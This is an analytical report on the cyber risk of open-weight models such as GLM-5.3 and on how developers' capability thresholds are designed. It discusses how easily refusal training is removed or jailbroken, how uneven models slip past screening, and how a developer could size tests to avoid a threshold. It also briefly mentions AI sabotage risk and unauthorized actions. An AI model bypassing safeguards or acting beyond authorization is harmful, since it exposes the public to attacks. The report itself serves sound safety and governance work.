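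With open weights, the developer loses nearly all of this control. Baptista (2026) notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* that once the files have spread, the developer has less ability to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. Hardware is still an obstacle for some users. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which at one byte each need about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. A novice would have to rent servers or pay a company that hosts the model, but a criminal group could afford either.

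| Form of release | What the developer can still do | Consequence for a model that finds flaws well but works poorly alone |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored service | Screen requests, close accounts, change safeguards | Misuse of discovery is hard to recognize; intrusions are easier to spot |
| Vetted access | All of that, and choose the users | Defenders keep most of the benefit; a few capable attackers may get in |
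| Open weights | Very little once people have copied the files | Attackers work unobserved, can remove refusals and can train the weak skills |

Weak autonomy is a less lasting reassurance in an open-weight model than in a closed one, because outsiders can train the model further. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, appears to have the same base model as Kimi K3 and to differ mainly in its later training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It scored 81% on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 likewise improved on GLM-5.2 through post-training alone.

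A criminal group would struggle to match those gains, which came from companies with large computing budgets. But it may not have to, because another company can improve an open model for commercial reasons and publish the result. The group could then remove the model's refusals, which takes much less effort than adding a skill. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) reports that researchers have found it easy to undo an open model's safety training.

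### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai withheld GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks after announcing the model on August 14, 2026, and accounts differ on who could use it in the meantime. Axios described a tiered programme that gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. KrASIA reported that the limits applied only to the most sensitive security functions, which partners and verified users could reach through "trusted access". DeepLearning.AI's article lists subscriptions and an API as available at launch. Most likely, paying customers could use the ordinary model immediately while Z.ai restricted some of its security functions. The restrictions became mostly ineffective once the weights were public.

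*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights. It also lists the protections Z.ai said it had added: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the model itself, so someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers can leave out the screening and monitoring.

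The training has performed badly in tests. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. Even a 64% success rate would leave little protection, because if attempts were independent, an attacker would get through at least once in three tries about 95% of the time. Attackers running the model on their own computers can retry for almost no money, and nobody else sees the failed attempts.

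Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it gains if customers and governments come to see open models as unsafe. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has a similar interest, and warned three days after the launch that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, by contrast, wants the United States to develop more open models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change made a non-commercial argument for openness, telling Newsroom America that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power.

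Independent results support Anthropic's. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, and Pogorelec notes that Irregular tested the officially released version. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI found that the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-security or dual-use biology tasks. CAISI was less severe, calling GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", though that verdict covers more than refusals.

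The comparison with Claude is less informative because Anthropic also screens requests to its closed models automatically. A fair test of refusal training alone would compare the models without those outside filters. A closed model that resists simple techniques may still be vulnerable to determined attackers. Several groups got Claude to develop exploits, although Anthropic could see those users and ban them.

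Assessors should test GLM-5.3 as though it had no safeguards, because most attackers could remove the ones it has in an afternoon. An assessor who records a refusal as a failure is measuring those safeguards rather than the model's ability to do the task.

### Lowering one dangerous skill

If refusals are easy to remove, a developer could try to leave the dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyberattack material from the training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding skills. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

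Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, so this is one of the few cases where the effect of filtering can be measured. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results of the company's in-house test, in which a model has to find and exploit real flaws.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
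| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the unfiltered version's 57.2-point gain over Kimi K3. An attacker might recover those 9.5 points with a better scaffold, the software around the model. NSFOCUS's scaffold raised GLM-5.3's score by 10.5 points on a different test, CyberGym.

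The filtering may have done so little because Moonshot applied it late. If K3.1 Pro does share a base model with Kimi K3, filtering during later training could not remove what the base model had already learned. Another possibility is that exploiting software is mostly an application of general skill. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train that model for security work and that its abilities followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, a developer could not remove much more of the dangerous skill without making the model worse at programming.

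Filtering doesn't seem to have hurt K3.1 Pro's coding ability much. Moonshot reports 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Measuring any loss would require the unfiltered version's score on the same test, which developers should publish alongside the security scores.

GLM-5.3 may be a better candidate for this treatment than K3.1 Pro was. If Z.ai had left out its deliberate training in vulnerability discovery, the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to build exploits would probably both have fallen by more than a sixth of the gain. The model would also have been less useful to maintainers, who need to find flaws as much as attackers do. No published result shows that a developer can remove a model's ability to exploit flaws while keeping its ability to find them.

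Filtering can also be undone in an open model. Records of old vulnerabilities are public, and anyone with enough computing power could train the model on them. The protection filtering gives therefore depends on the cost of restoring the lost skill. If a few thousand dollars of training brings K3.1 Pro back to 90%, filtering stops only casual misuse, but if it takes millions, filtering also stops most criminal groups.

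Even a lasting reduction would matter little while an equally skilled model is available elsewhere. According to Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which an attacker could download, scores higher than K3.1 Pro. The release therefore added little to what open models could already do on this test, which fits Moonshot's stated aim of not raising the limit. The policy would do more good if the developers of the other leading open models followed it too.

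### The lag as preparation time

A closed model usually reaches a given level of skill some months before any open model does. Defenders who can use the closed model in that period can look for and fix the flaws that attackers will later be able to find, but the lag is useful only to the extent that they do so.

To give defenders a head start, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 only to a selected group of them, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai's two-week delay puts the public release of GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, about 143 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 was still weaker than Mythos Preview at finishing exploits, so defenders had a longer head start on that skill.

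Epoch AI estimates that, as of October, open-weight models were six to seven months behind on cyber. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases this estimate on an index that combines security tests into one score. GLM-5.3, the best open model on the index, scored 160. That places it between GPT-5.4, which came out in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which came out in April and scored 162 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Mythos Preview scored 165, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra led with 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

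That estimate counts back from October, but attackers could download GLM-5.3 from the end of August. Counting back from then gives roughly four and a half to five and a half months, which is the more relevant figure for defenders' preparation. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) shows the same effect in a measure of general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grew only because no better open model had appeared.

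| Measure | Open model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General ability, same index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |
| Combined security index, Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | About 4½ to 5½ months |
| Triggering known flaws, CyberGym | GLM-5.3 | No measurable lag behind the leaders of August 2026 |

An average over many skills can hide the case in the last row. Suppose an open model matches the frontier in finding flaws, but is six months behind in building exploits and twelve months behind in working through a network. Its average lag is six months, so a defender who relied on the average would expect to have six months to fix flaws that attackers can already find.

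Defenders' preparation time therefore depends on the model's lag in the skill a particular attacker lacks. A ransomware group with experienced operators but no zero-days needs help finding new vulnerabilities, so the preparation time may be close to zero. A novice needs a model with long-horizon autonomy, where AISI measured a lag of nearly seven months for GLM-5.2 on its simulated network, compared with about four months on short tasks.

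The lack of a lag on CyberGym calls for some caution, because models working without special software score close together near the top of that test. An older closed model may have scored only a point or two lower. If so, defenders had the skill for longer than the table suggests. Comparing old and new models on unfamiliar code would settle this.

AISI also found that the lag had shrunk from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026. The Decoder reports the institute's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare. Raschka dates the frontier by models that anyone could use, and notes that the labs may have had equally good private models earlier. Those private models give defenders more preparation time than the published lag only if defenders outside the lab get access to them.

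### Cheap discovery and slow repair

Models have made it much cheaper to find flaws. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview on OpenBSD about a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and found a serious 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. A maintainer can do the same with GLM-5.3 without asking an American company for permission or sending private code to anyone. Moonshot makes this argument for open models generally, pointing to older systems that receive little attention.

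Repair has not kept pace with discovery. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic caused part of the delay by paying professionals to check each serious report before sending it, so as not to swamp the maintainers. Those checks could become lighter, because the reviewers' severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%.

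Judging by Z.ai's figures, a two-week delay is short compared with the time a small team would need to fix the flaws AI models find. Z.ai's models found 2,436 flaws, or about nine per project. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that 1,097 were of medium to high severity, or about four per project. A small team that fixed one a week would need a month for the more serious flaws and two months for all of them. The flaws are probably spread less evenly than this, with a few large projects receiving far more than nine.

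Four and a half months is also a short time for defenders to prepare. Anthropic allows up to 135 days between reporting a flaw to a maintainer and publishing the details. For a flaw reported on April 7, that limit would have fallen on August 20, about a week before GLM-5.3's weights were released and anyone could run the model. For one reported on June 1, it would have fallen on October 14, more than six weeks after the release. Many maintainers work faster than the limit, but users then have to install the fix. Until they do, the published fix can help attackers, as *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) showed with Firefox.

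Defenders also have to find the flaws an attacker would use. Suppose an attacker's model could find 1,000 flaws in a set of programs, and defenders find and fix 80% of them. Two hundred remain, and the attacker may need only one. The fixes therefore don't reduce the danger by 80%, though they still help, because the attacker has to search longer and has fewer victims to choose from.

Over a longer period, the balance should shift towards defenders. Carlini and colleagues compare language models with fuzzers, automated testing programs such as those OSS-Fuzz runs. As people feared when fuzzers first appeared, attackers used them to find flaws, but fuzzers are now an essential part of defence. A language model can also check new code before its developers release it, when a flaw is easy to fix and has harmed no one. This argument is convincing for large software companies but much weaker for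 a hospital running equipment that nobody updates.

Delaying bad actors' access to a dangerous model can be worthwhile even if they eventually get it. Every month between a closed model's arrival and an open equivalent lets maintainers fix more flaws, but the delay achieves very little unless they have the closed model and people to do the work. An article in the policy publication Lawfare concludes that governments should concentrate on strengthening their defences, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That may be right about preventing access permanently.

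### What the October disclosures show

About two months after GLM-5.3's weights became public, a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, including ones known as PHP2Shell and GitLab, became known as "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes it as the point when the risks were said to have started to materialize. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that incident responders were under strain. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, had a major security incident at the end of the month.

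A few weeks earlier, Lambert had argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as open weights in April. Lambert thought GLM-5.3 had reached that level of capability and saw little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert expected attacks to increase, but as a faster continuation of an existing trend. After the October disclosures, Lambert largely stood by this argument but admitted being nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly, forced change in how the industry works with software.

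GLM-5.3's first months are poor evidence of what would have happened if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for more than four months before GLM-5.3 came out, and an April leak would have given them no such head start. GLM-5.3 also completed far fewer exploits than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. A calm September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start protected defenders.

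Lambert has a stronger case when he criticizes predictions of immediate catastrophe. In April, the podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Nothing on that scale had followed the release of GLM-5.3 by the end of October. Two months is a short time to judge by, though, because attackers need time to build tools and victims often discover a theft long after it happens.

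The October events are weaker evidence of harm than their name suggests. A disclosure means that somebody found a flaw and reported it, as defenders are supposed to do. A steep rise in disclosures could precede a period of greater safety, though attackers can also learn from disclosures where to look in systems that nobody has updated.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
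| Many critical disclosures in October 2026 | People were finding and reporting more serious flaws | How many they found with AI, and how many attackers used first |
| The Binance incident | A serious attack on a large company | Whether AI played any part; Lambert notes the industry's long history of hacks |
| Intrusions that Anthropic traced to users of Claude | AI did part of the work in real thefts and espionage | How much the same people would have done without it |
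| Attacks on government bodies in an Asian country by mid-August, reported by Booz Allen | Suspected Chinese state actors reportedly used autonomous tools | Which model they used; GLM-5.3's weights were not yet public |

None of this ties a particular loss to GLM-5.3. The lack of a link is weaker evidence that the model has caused no losses than it would be for a closed model, whose developer can search its records for signs of misuse. Nobody keeps such records for a model running on an attacker's own computers, so investigators depend on whatever the attacker leaves behind. If they could identify the model in one attack out of 20, there would be about a 60% chance that they missed it in all of ten attacks that used GLM-5.3.

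Total losses from cybercrime won't show how much GLM-5.3 contributed, because frontier models, defenders' tools and criminals' habits all changed in the same months. A change in who uses zero-days would be a more specific sign. If the model's main effect is to supply zero-days to competent groups that lacked them, gangs that previously got in with stolen passwords should begin using them against mid-sized companies.

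## Deciding whether a safety threshold has been crossed

A change in who uses zero-days would become visible only after a model's release, when the developer can no longer act on it. Several leading developers have therefore set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which their safety policies require stronger safeguards or a halt. Each policy covers only that company's own models, so none of them binds Z.ai. The thresholds are still useful for assessing a model like GLM-5.3, and the result can depend on whether "and" or "or" joins a threshold's conditions.

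### What the thresholds require

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is rated High, one of two levels for cybersecurity, if it removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations. A model can do this by automating either whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It can therefore be High without being able to work through a network, but it apparently has to exploit vulnerabilities as well as find them.

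GLM-5.3 does both. It fully exploited 7 of 41 flaws in the Japanese institute's test, and it built working attacks on six versions of Firefox in Epoch AI's experiment. OpenAI's practice also suggests that High doesn't require success on a cyber range. *Path to Astra* (2026) says that OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. OpenAI's leading model that month, GPT-5.3-Codex, completed none of ten runs on The Last Ones, according to results collected by Anterola and colleagues.

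A model that found flaws but couldn't exploit them would be harder to classify. OpenAI introduces its two routes with the word "including", which suggests they are examples. So the company could decide that finding many new vulnerabilities removes a bottleneck by itself, but the wording doesn't require it to.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, adds another ambiguity. Its Tier 2 description repeats the High threshold, including the "or", but the examples beside it join several abilities with "and", among them running sustained campaigns and operating consistently. An assessor who went by the description would place GLM-5.3 in Tier 2, while one who used the examples as a checklist might not.

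A model can also reach OpenAI's higher level, Critical, in two ways. It can find and build working zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets from a general instruction. GLM-5.3 probably can't do either, since Epoch AI did not get it to compromise Chrome. But a model could reach even this level without working its way through a company network.

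OpenAI keeps long-range autonomy in a separate list of abilities that it studies but has not given thresholds. It lists weak autonomy among the possible arguments that a model won't cause harm on its own initiative, but not among the arguments that malicious users can't misuse the model. This is sensible, because a malicious user can supply the planning.

Amazon's threshold, described earlier, requires a model to help a moderately skilled person both discover valuable vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation. GLM-5.3 probably meets it, although Epoch AI's researchers were more than moderately skilled. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model crosses the threshold if its help with high-impact attacks adds expected harm "at severe scale". Applying that test to GLM-5.3 requires a harm estimate, and the published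 estimates are too uncertain to show whether the model crosses the threshold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 described worrying cyber abilities without setting a threshold for them, and version 3.0 dropped the category in February 2026. The thresholds in version 3.4, effective July 8, cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic describes how it assesses and mitigates cyber offence in a separate compliance framework, which California law requires.

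| Threshold | A model that only finds flaws | GLM-5.3 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Unclear | Crossed | Discovery with exploitation is enough; work inside a network isn't required |
| OpenAI, Critical | Not crossed | Probably not crossed | It has succeeded against one hardened product, not many |
| Amazon | Not crossed | Probably crossed | Both discovery and automated exploitation are necessary |
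| Google DeepMind | Depends on the harm estimate | Depends on the harm estimate | The test is added harm, whatever the mix of skills |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No threshold to cross | No threshold to cross | The policy has no cyber category |

A developer can act cautiously without a threshold. In April 2026, OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced safeguards and a trusted access programme. Anthropic had no threshold to apply to Claude Mythos Preview, but it took the stricter measure of limiting the model to selected defenders. However, outsiders could compare OpenAI's decision with a published commitment, whereas Anthropic acted at its own discretion.

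Companies' published safety commitments are often vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores cover only written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

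Deciding that an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 has crossed the threshold could also weaken the protections on closed models. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer.

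### How such a model escapes notice

Thorough evaluations are expensive, so developers and regulators need a way to choose which models to test. Most of the obvious methods work badly for a model with one outstanding skill.

Screening models by general ability can miss one that is close to the frontier in a single dangerous skill. CAISI put GLM-5.2 about six months behind the frontier overall and four months behind in cyber. A regulator that tested only models within five months of the overall frontier would have skipped it, even though its cyber ability was within that limit. Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. The company promises a risk analysis between its regular reports when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose biological, misalignment or research risks it has already analysed. A model that had improved only at finding vulnerabilities might not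 trigger this analysis.

California's SB 53 instead selects models by training compute, the number of calculations used to train them, as Anthropic noted when it endorsed the bill. The threshold is 10²⁶ operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token. A model that uses 40 billion of its parameters at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens would therefore need 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. Even if security training then doubled the total, the model would remain far below the threshold. Compute is therefore a poor basis for deciding that a model is safe, but it is still a reasonable basis for deciding who must publish a safety policy, because developers can calculate it in advance and it spares small companies the paperwork.

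An average score can hide a dangerous skill, just as an average lag can. A model that scores 95% on discovery and 45% on each of four other skills averages 55%, less than a model that scores 60% on all five.

A model can also change after its developer has tested it. GLM-5.3's gains came from post-training, so a policy that required new tests only after new pretraining would have cleared it based on its predecessor's results. OpenAI's rules partly avoid this problem because they cover incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. But OpenAI also presumes that a further-trained version of a model below High needs no extra measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability, and finding such a reason requires at least a quick test.

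### Testing general ability and hazards separately

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models trail the leaders. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, designed it so that these developers could start with inexpensive tests. A model stays under the lighter rules only if it meets three conditions:

1. It scores below set limits on every test of general ability, such as question-answering, mathematics and programming.
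2. It scores below separate limits on every test related to a hazard, including cyberattacks.
3. The developer has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

Failing any one of these triggers the fuller measures, so a poor mathematics score can't offset a good score at finding flaws. For the cyber hazard, METR suggests eyeballvul, a benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in real code. Its F1 score penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, which makes it a useful complement to CyberGym, where the model is told that a flaw exists.

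The template leaves the limits blank, and its reference scores come from models from 2024 or earlier. If the limits were set below those scores, GLM-5.3 would exceed them and fail the test of general ability. The separate hazard test would matter more if developers raised the general limits to keep pace with newer models.

METR's third condition could usefully include security. Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to discover vulnerabilities, and a developer knows about that kind of warning sign before running any test. A rule requiring a full evaluation of any model specially trained to find or exploit flaws would add little burden and would have applied to GLM-5.3.

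The fuller measures have a gap too, because METR lets a developer argue that a model lacks a hazardous ability by comparing its *general* ability with that of a model already evaluated. For a model that matches the frontier in only one skill, this brings back the error that the separate tests prevent. The required response to a cyber hazard is also weak. The developer only has to study whether the model could do catastrophic damage out of proportion to its defensive value, and then "consider" restrictions.

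METR asks for a new full evaluation when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, or after six months. Suppose Z.ai had fully evaluated GLM-5.2 on its release on June 16. If the additional training for GLM-5.3 didn't bring it to four times the effective compute, the next evaluation would be due on December 16, about 110 days after GLM-5.3's weights became public.

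### Four ways to combine skills

After testing each skill, an assessor needs a rule for turning the results into one decision. The table applies four possible rules to imaginary models. The numbers in brackets are scores out of 100 for finding flaws, building exploits and working through a network.

| Model | Any skill reaches 80 | All skills reach 60 | Average reaches 65 | Separate threat models |
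|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven, like GLM-5.3 (95, 60, 30) | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| All-rounder (70, 70, 70) | Not crossed | Crossed | Crossed | Crossed |
| Intruder (30, 30, 95) | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Crossed |
| Finder only (95, 10, 10) | Crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed | Not crossed |

The last column uses three threat models. A skilled group without zero-days needs a model that scores 80 at finding flaws and 50 at building exploits. A gang that has stolen passwords and wants intrusions to run unattended needs a model that scores 80 at working through a network. A novice needs a model that scores at least 60 at everything.

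One possible rule is that any dangerous skill triggers safeguards. This suits software security, where people can often carry out the stages of an attack that the model can't, and many attackers can use the same exploit. The rule is also simple to audit. However, it produces false alarms for tools that find flaws but give attackers little they can use, and the unneeded safeguards are expensive. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and warns that safety checks sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work. The rule tends to miss models with broad abilities but no outstanding skill, which might still complete an attack.

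**All required skills must be present.** This rule fits autonomous misuse, because a single step that the model can't do stops the attack if it has to work alone. It also works for biological threats if the user can't do the laboratory work. False alarms are rare, though a model may pass a separate test of each skill and still be unable to combine them. But the rule misses serious threats. It would clear GLM-5.3 because of its weak results inside a network, even for criminals who have operators to do that part.

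**A weighted score has to reach a limit.** Combining many tests reduces the effect of chance in any one of them, and a single number is convenient for ranking dozens of models. But if two of the tests measure nearly the same skill, the score counts that skill twice and can cause a false alarm. The score also misses uneven models unless the weights favour their strengths. With weights of 50%, 30% and 20% instead of equal ones, the model like GLM-5.3 would score 71.5 and cross the limit, so a developer that chose the weights after seeing the results could get either answer.

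**Each threat model has its own threshold.** Evaluators check whether a particular attacker now has what they lacked, which is the most relevant question. The answer also indicates the right safeguard, since a skilled group and an unattended model call for different ones. However, this rule covers only the threats that somebody has thought of. In the example, the model that only finds flaws crosses no threshold, though a state team with its own exploit writers might find it very useful. Using several thresholds also increases the chance of a false alarm. If five independent tests each have a 5% false-alarm rate, at least one will raise a false alarm 23% of the time.

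Separate threat models are the best basis for the final decision. They take a lot of work, so it makes sense to use the simpler any-skill rule first to decide which AI models need the full assessment. A false alarm at that stage then leads to some extra testing rather than restrictions on users.

### Graduated thresholds and the single lucky run

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds that every company would share. The thresholds rise from assisted multi-step operations to autonomous vulnerability discovery, and then to autonomous intrusion into hardened targets. Companies could set stricter limits, and the thresholds would inform release decisions without determining them. No existing body could enforce the thresholds. SB 53, for example, penalizes a company for breaking its own framework, not for failing to meet a shared standard.

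The authors track the discovery of software flaws separately from complete attacks, partly because the two abilities don't advance together. They cite an analysis that put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development but showed a less clear advantage in finding flaws. They consider the discovery milestone already passed for open-source software because TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents, found 203 confirmed zero-days.

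Assessors need separate tracks for a model with uneven skills. GLM-5.2 had no reported completion of The Last Ones, so it would not have reached the lowest rung, but it could still find real flaws, a skill placed on a higher rung. Assessors who tested the rungs in order and stopped at the first failure would never test the skill that mattered.

The discovery rung also needs a new test. Anterola and colleagues propose CyberGym and call it unsaturated, with top models solving about 20% of tasks. By August 2026, the top models were solving about 84%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the strongest ones.

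The lowest rung applies when a model's rate of completing The Last Ones is "distinguishable from zero". Evaluators fix the number of runs in advance and allow 100 million tokens per run. They then calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for the success rate. The model crosses the threshold if the lower end of the interval is above zero. This rule is meant to keep the decision from depending on "a single noisy draw".

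The rule does not achieve that, because it requires only one success, however many runs the evaluators choose. With one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is 1 − 0.975^(1/*n*), which is always above zero. It is 0.25% for ten runs and 0.025% for a hundred.

| Successes in ten runs | 95% interval | Lower end above zero | Lower end above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 31% | No | No |
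| 1 | 0.25% to 45% | Yes | No |
| 2 (GPT-5.5, first test) | 2.5% to 56% | Yes | No |
| 3 (GPT-5.5, later test) | 6.7% to 65% | Yes | Yes |
| 6 (Mythos Preview, newer version) | 26% to 88% | Yes | Yes |

One genuine success proves that the true success rate isn't zero, so the rule is consistent with its wording. But it offers no protection against a scoring error, a leaked solution or an accidental shortcut. The result also depends on how many runs the evaluators choose. A model with a true success rate of 1% would cross the threshold 10% of the time in ten runs and 63% of the time in a hundred. A developer that chose the number of runs itself could make its model less likely to cross the threshold by planning a small test.

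Requiring the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed a meaningful rate, such as 5%, would guard against one lucky run. With ten runs, the rule would require at least three successes. Under this rule, GPT-5.5 would have stayed below the threshold on its first test and crossed it on the later one. But the stricter rule would also miss more models that have the skill. A model that truly succeeds 20% of the time would get three or more successes in ten runs only 32% of the time. With 40 runs, the rule would require at least six successes, and the same model would reach that number 84% of the time.

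A two-step procedure would avoid most of both problems. The first success would trigger temporary safeguards and a check of the transcript for errors and shortcuts. The evaluators would then do 40 more runs and use only those to decide whether the threshold had been crossed. The 40 runs would cost about $1,840 at the $46 per run that AISI estimated for GLM-5.2.

### OpenAI's decision to pause some work on Astra

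On August 7, 2026, a week before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes this conclusion to internal tests over the preceding few days and to expert assessments. OpenAI acted because it lacked good evidence that Astra was below the threshold, though it did not claim that Astra had definitely reached it.

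OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited network access and monitoring of all of Astra's work as an agent. Other work continued. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards. Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold.

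OpenAI also stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest training run until August 28. Those measures were partly a response to the Hugging Face incident, which didn't involve Astra, so they can't be attributed entirely to the threshold.

Whether OpenAI followed its own policy is debatable. The *Preparedness Framework* requires it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI announced a partial pause. In its defence, it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, and it was introducing safeguards at the same time. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached this level, and on August 18 the update was still only planned. Stelling and colleagues' criticism applies here, since OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged its own compliance.

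On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The evidence it published concerned finding and exploiting flaws, not working through a network. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen the answers, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from a limited account. OpenAI therefore applied its highest cyber threshold based on the kind of skill in which GLM-5.3 is strongest, though Astra is much more skilled.

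OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with tighter limits on advanced security work. In tests that used techniques for getting round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, an attacker would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries, although monitoring might stop the attacker first.

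Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective (Anthropic, 2026). The company published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model instead of relying on that conclusion.

Treating a threshold as crossed until someone can rule that out is a good rule for irreversible decisions, such as publishing a model's weights. OpenAI could stop or resume work on Astra as evidence came in, but Z.ai could not recall GLM-5.3 once its weights were public. The rule needs a standard for what counts as ruling out a crossing. Without one, almost every model would count as having crossed the threshold, because a few failed runs rule out very little.

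### A decision record for a model like GLM-5.3

Suppose in late August 2026 a developer has an unreleased model with GLM-5.3's abilities and must decide whether to publish the weights. The developer has already run the tests that others ran on GLM-5.3 over the following two months. The developer's record might begin with these findings.

| Question | Finding | Confidence | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
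| Can the model supply a skilled group with exploits it lacks? | Yes | High that it can, moderate about how often | Level with the frontier within three to five points at triggering described flaws; working attacks on six Firefox versions |
| Can a novice carry out a whole attack with it? | Not shown, but not ruled out | Low | It completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once |
| Can it exploit many hardened systems unaided? | Probably not | Low to moderate | It succeeded against Firefox but not Chrome, after about $100,000 of spending on each |
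| Can it take over a hardened network unaided? | Probably not | Moderate | GPT-5.6 Sol, which is better at multi-stage attacks, failed every run on AISI's hardest range |
| Does it take actions that nobody authorized? | Unknown | None | Capability tests don't measure this |

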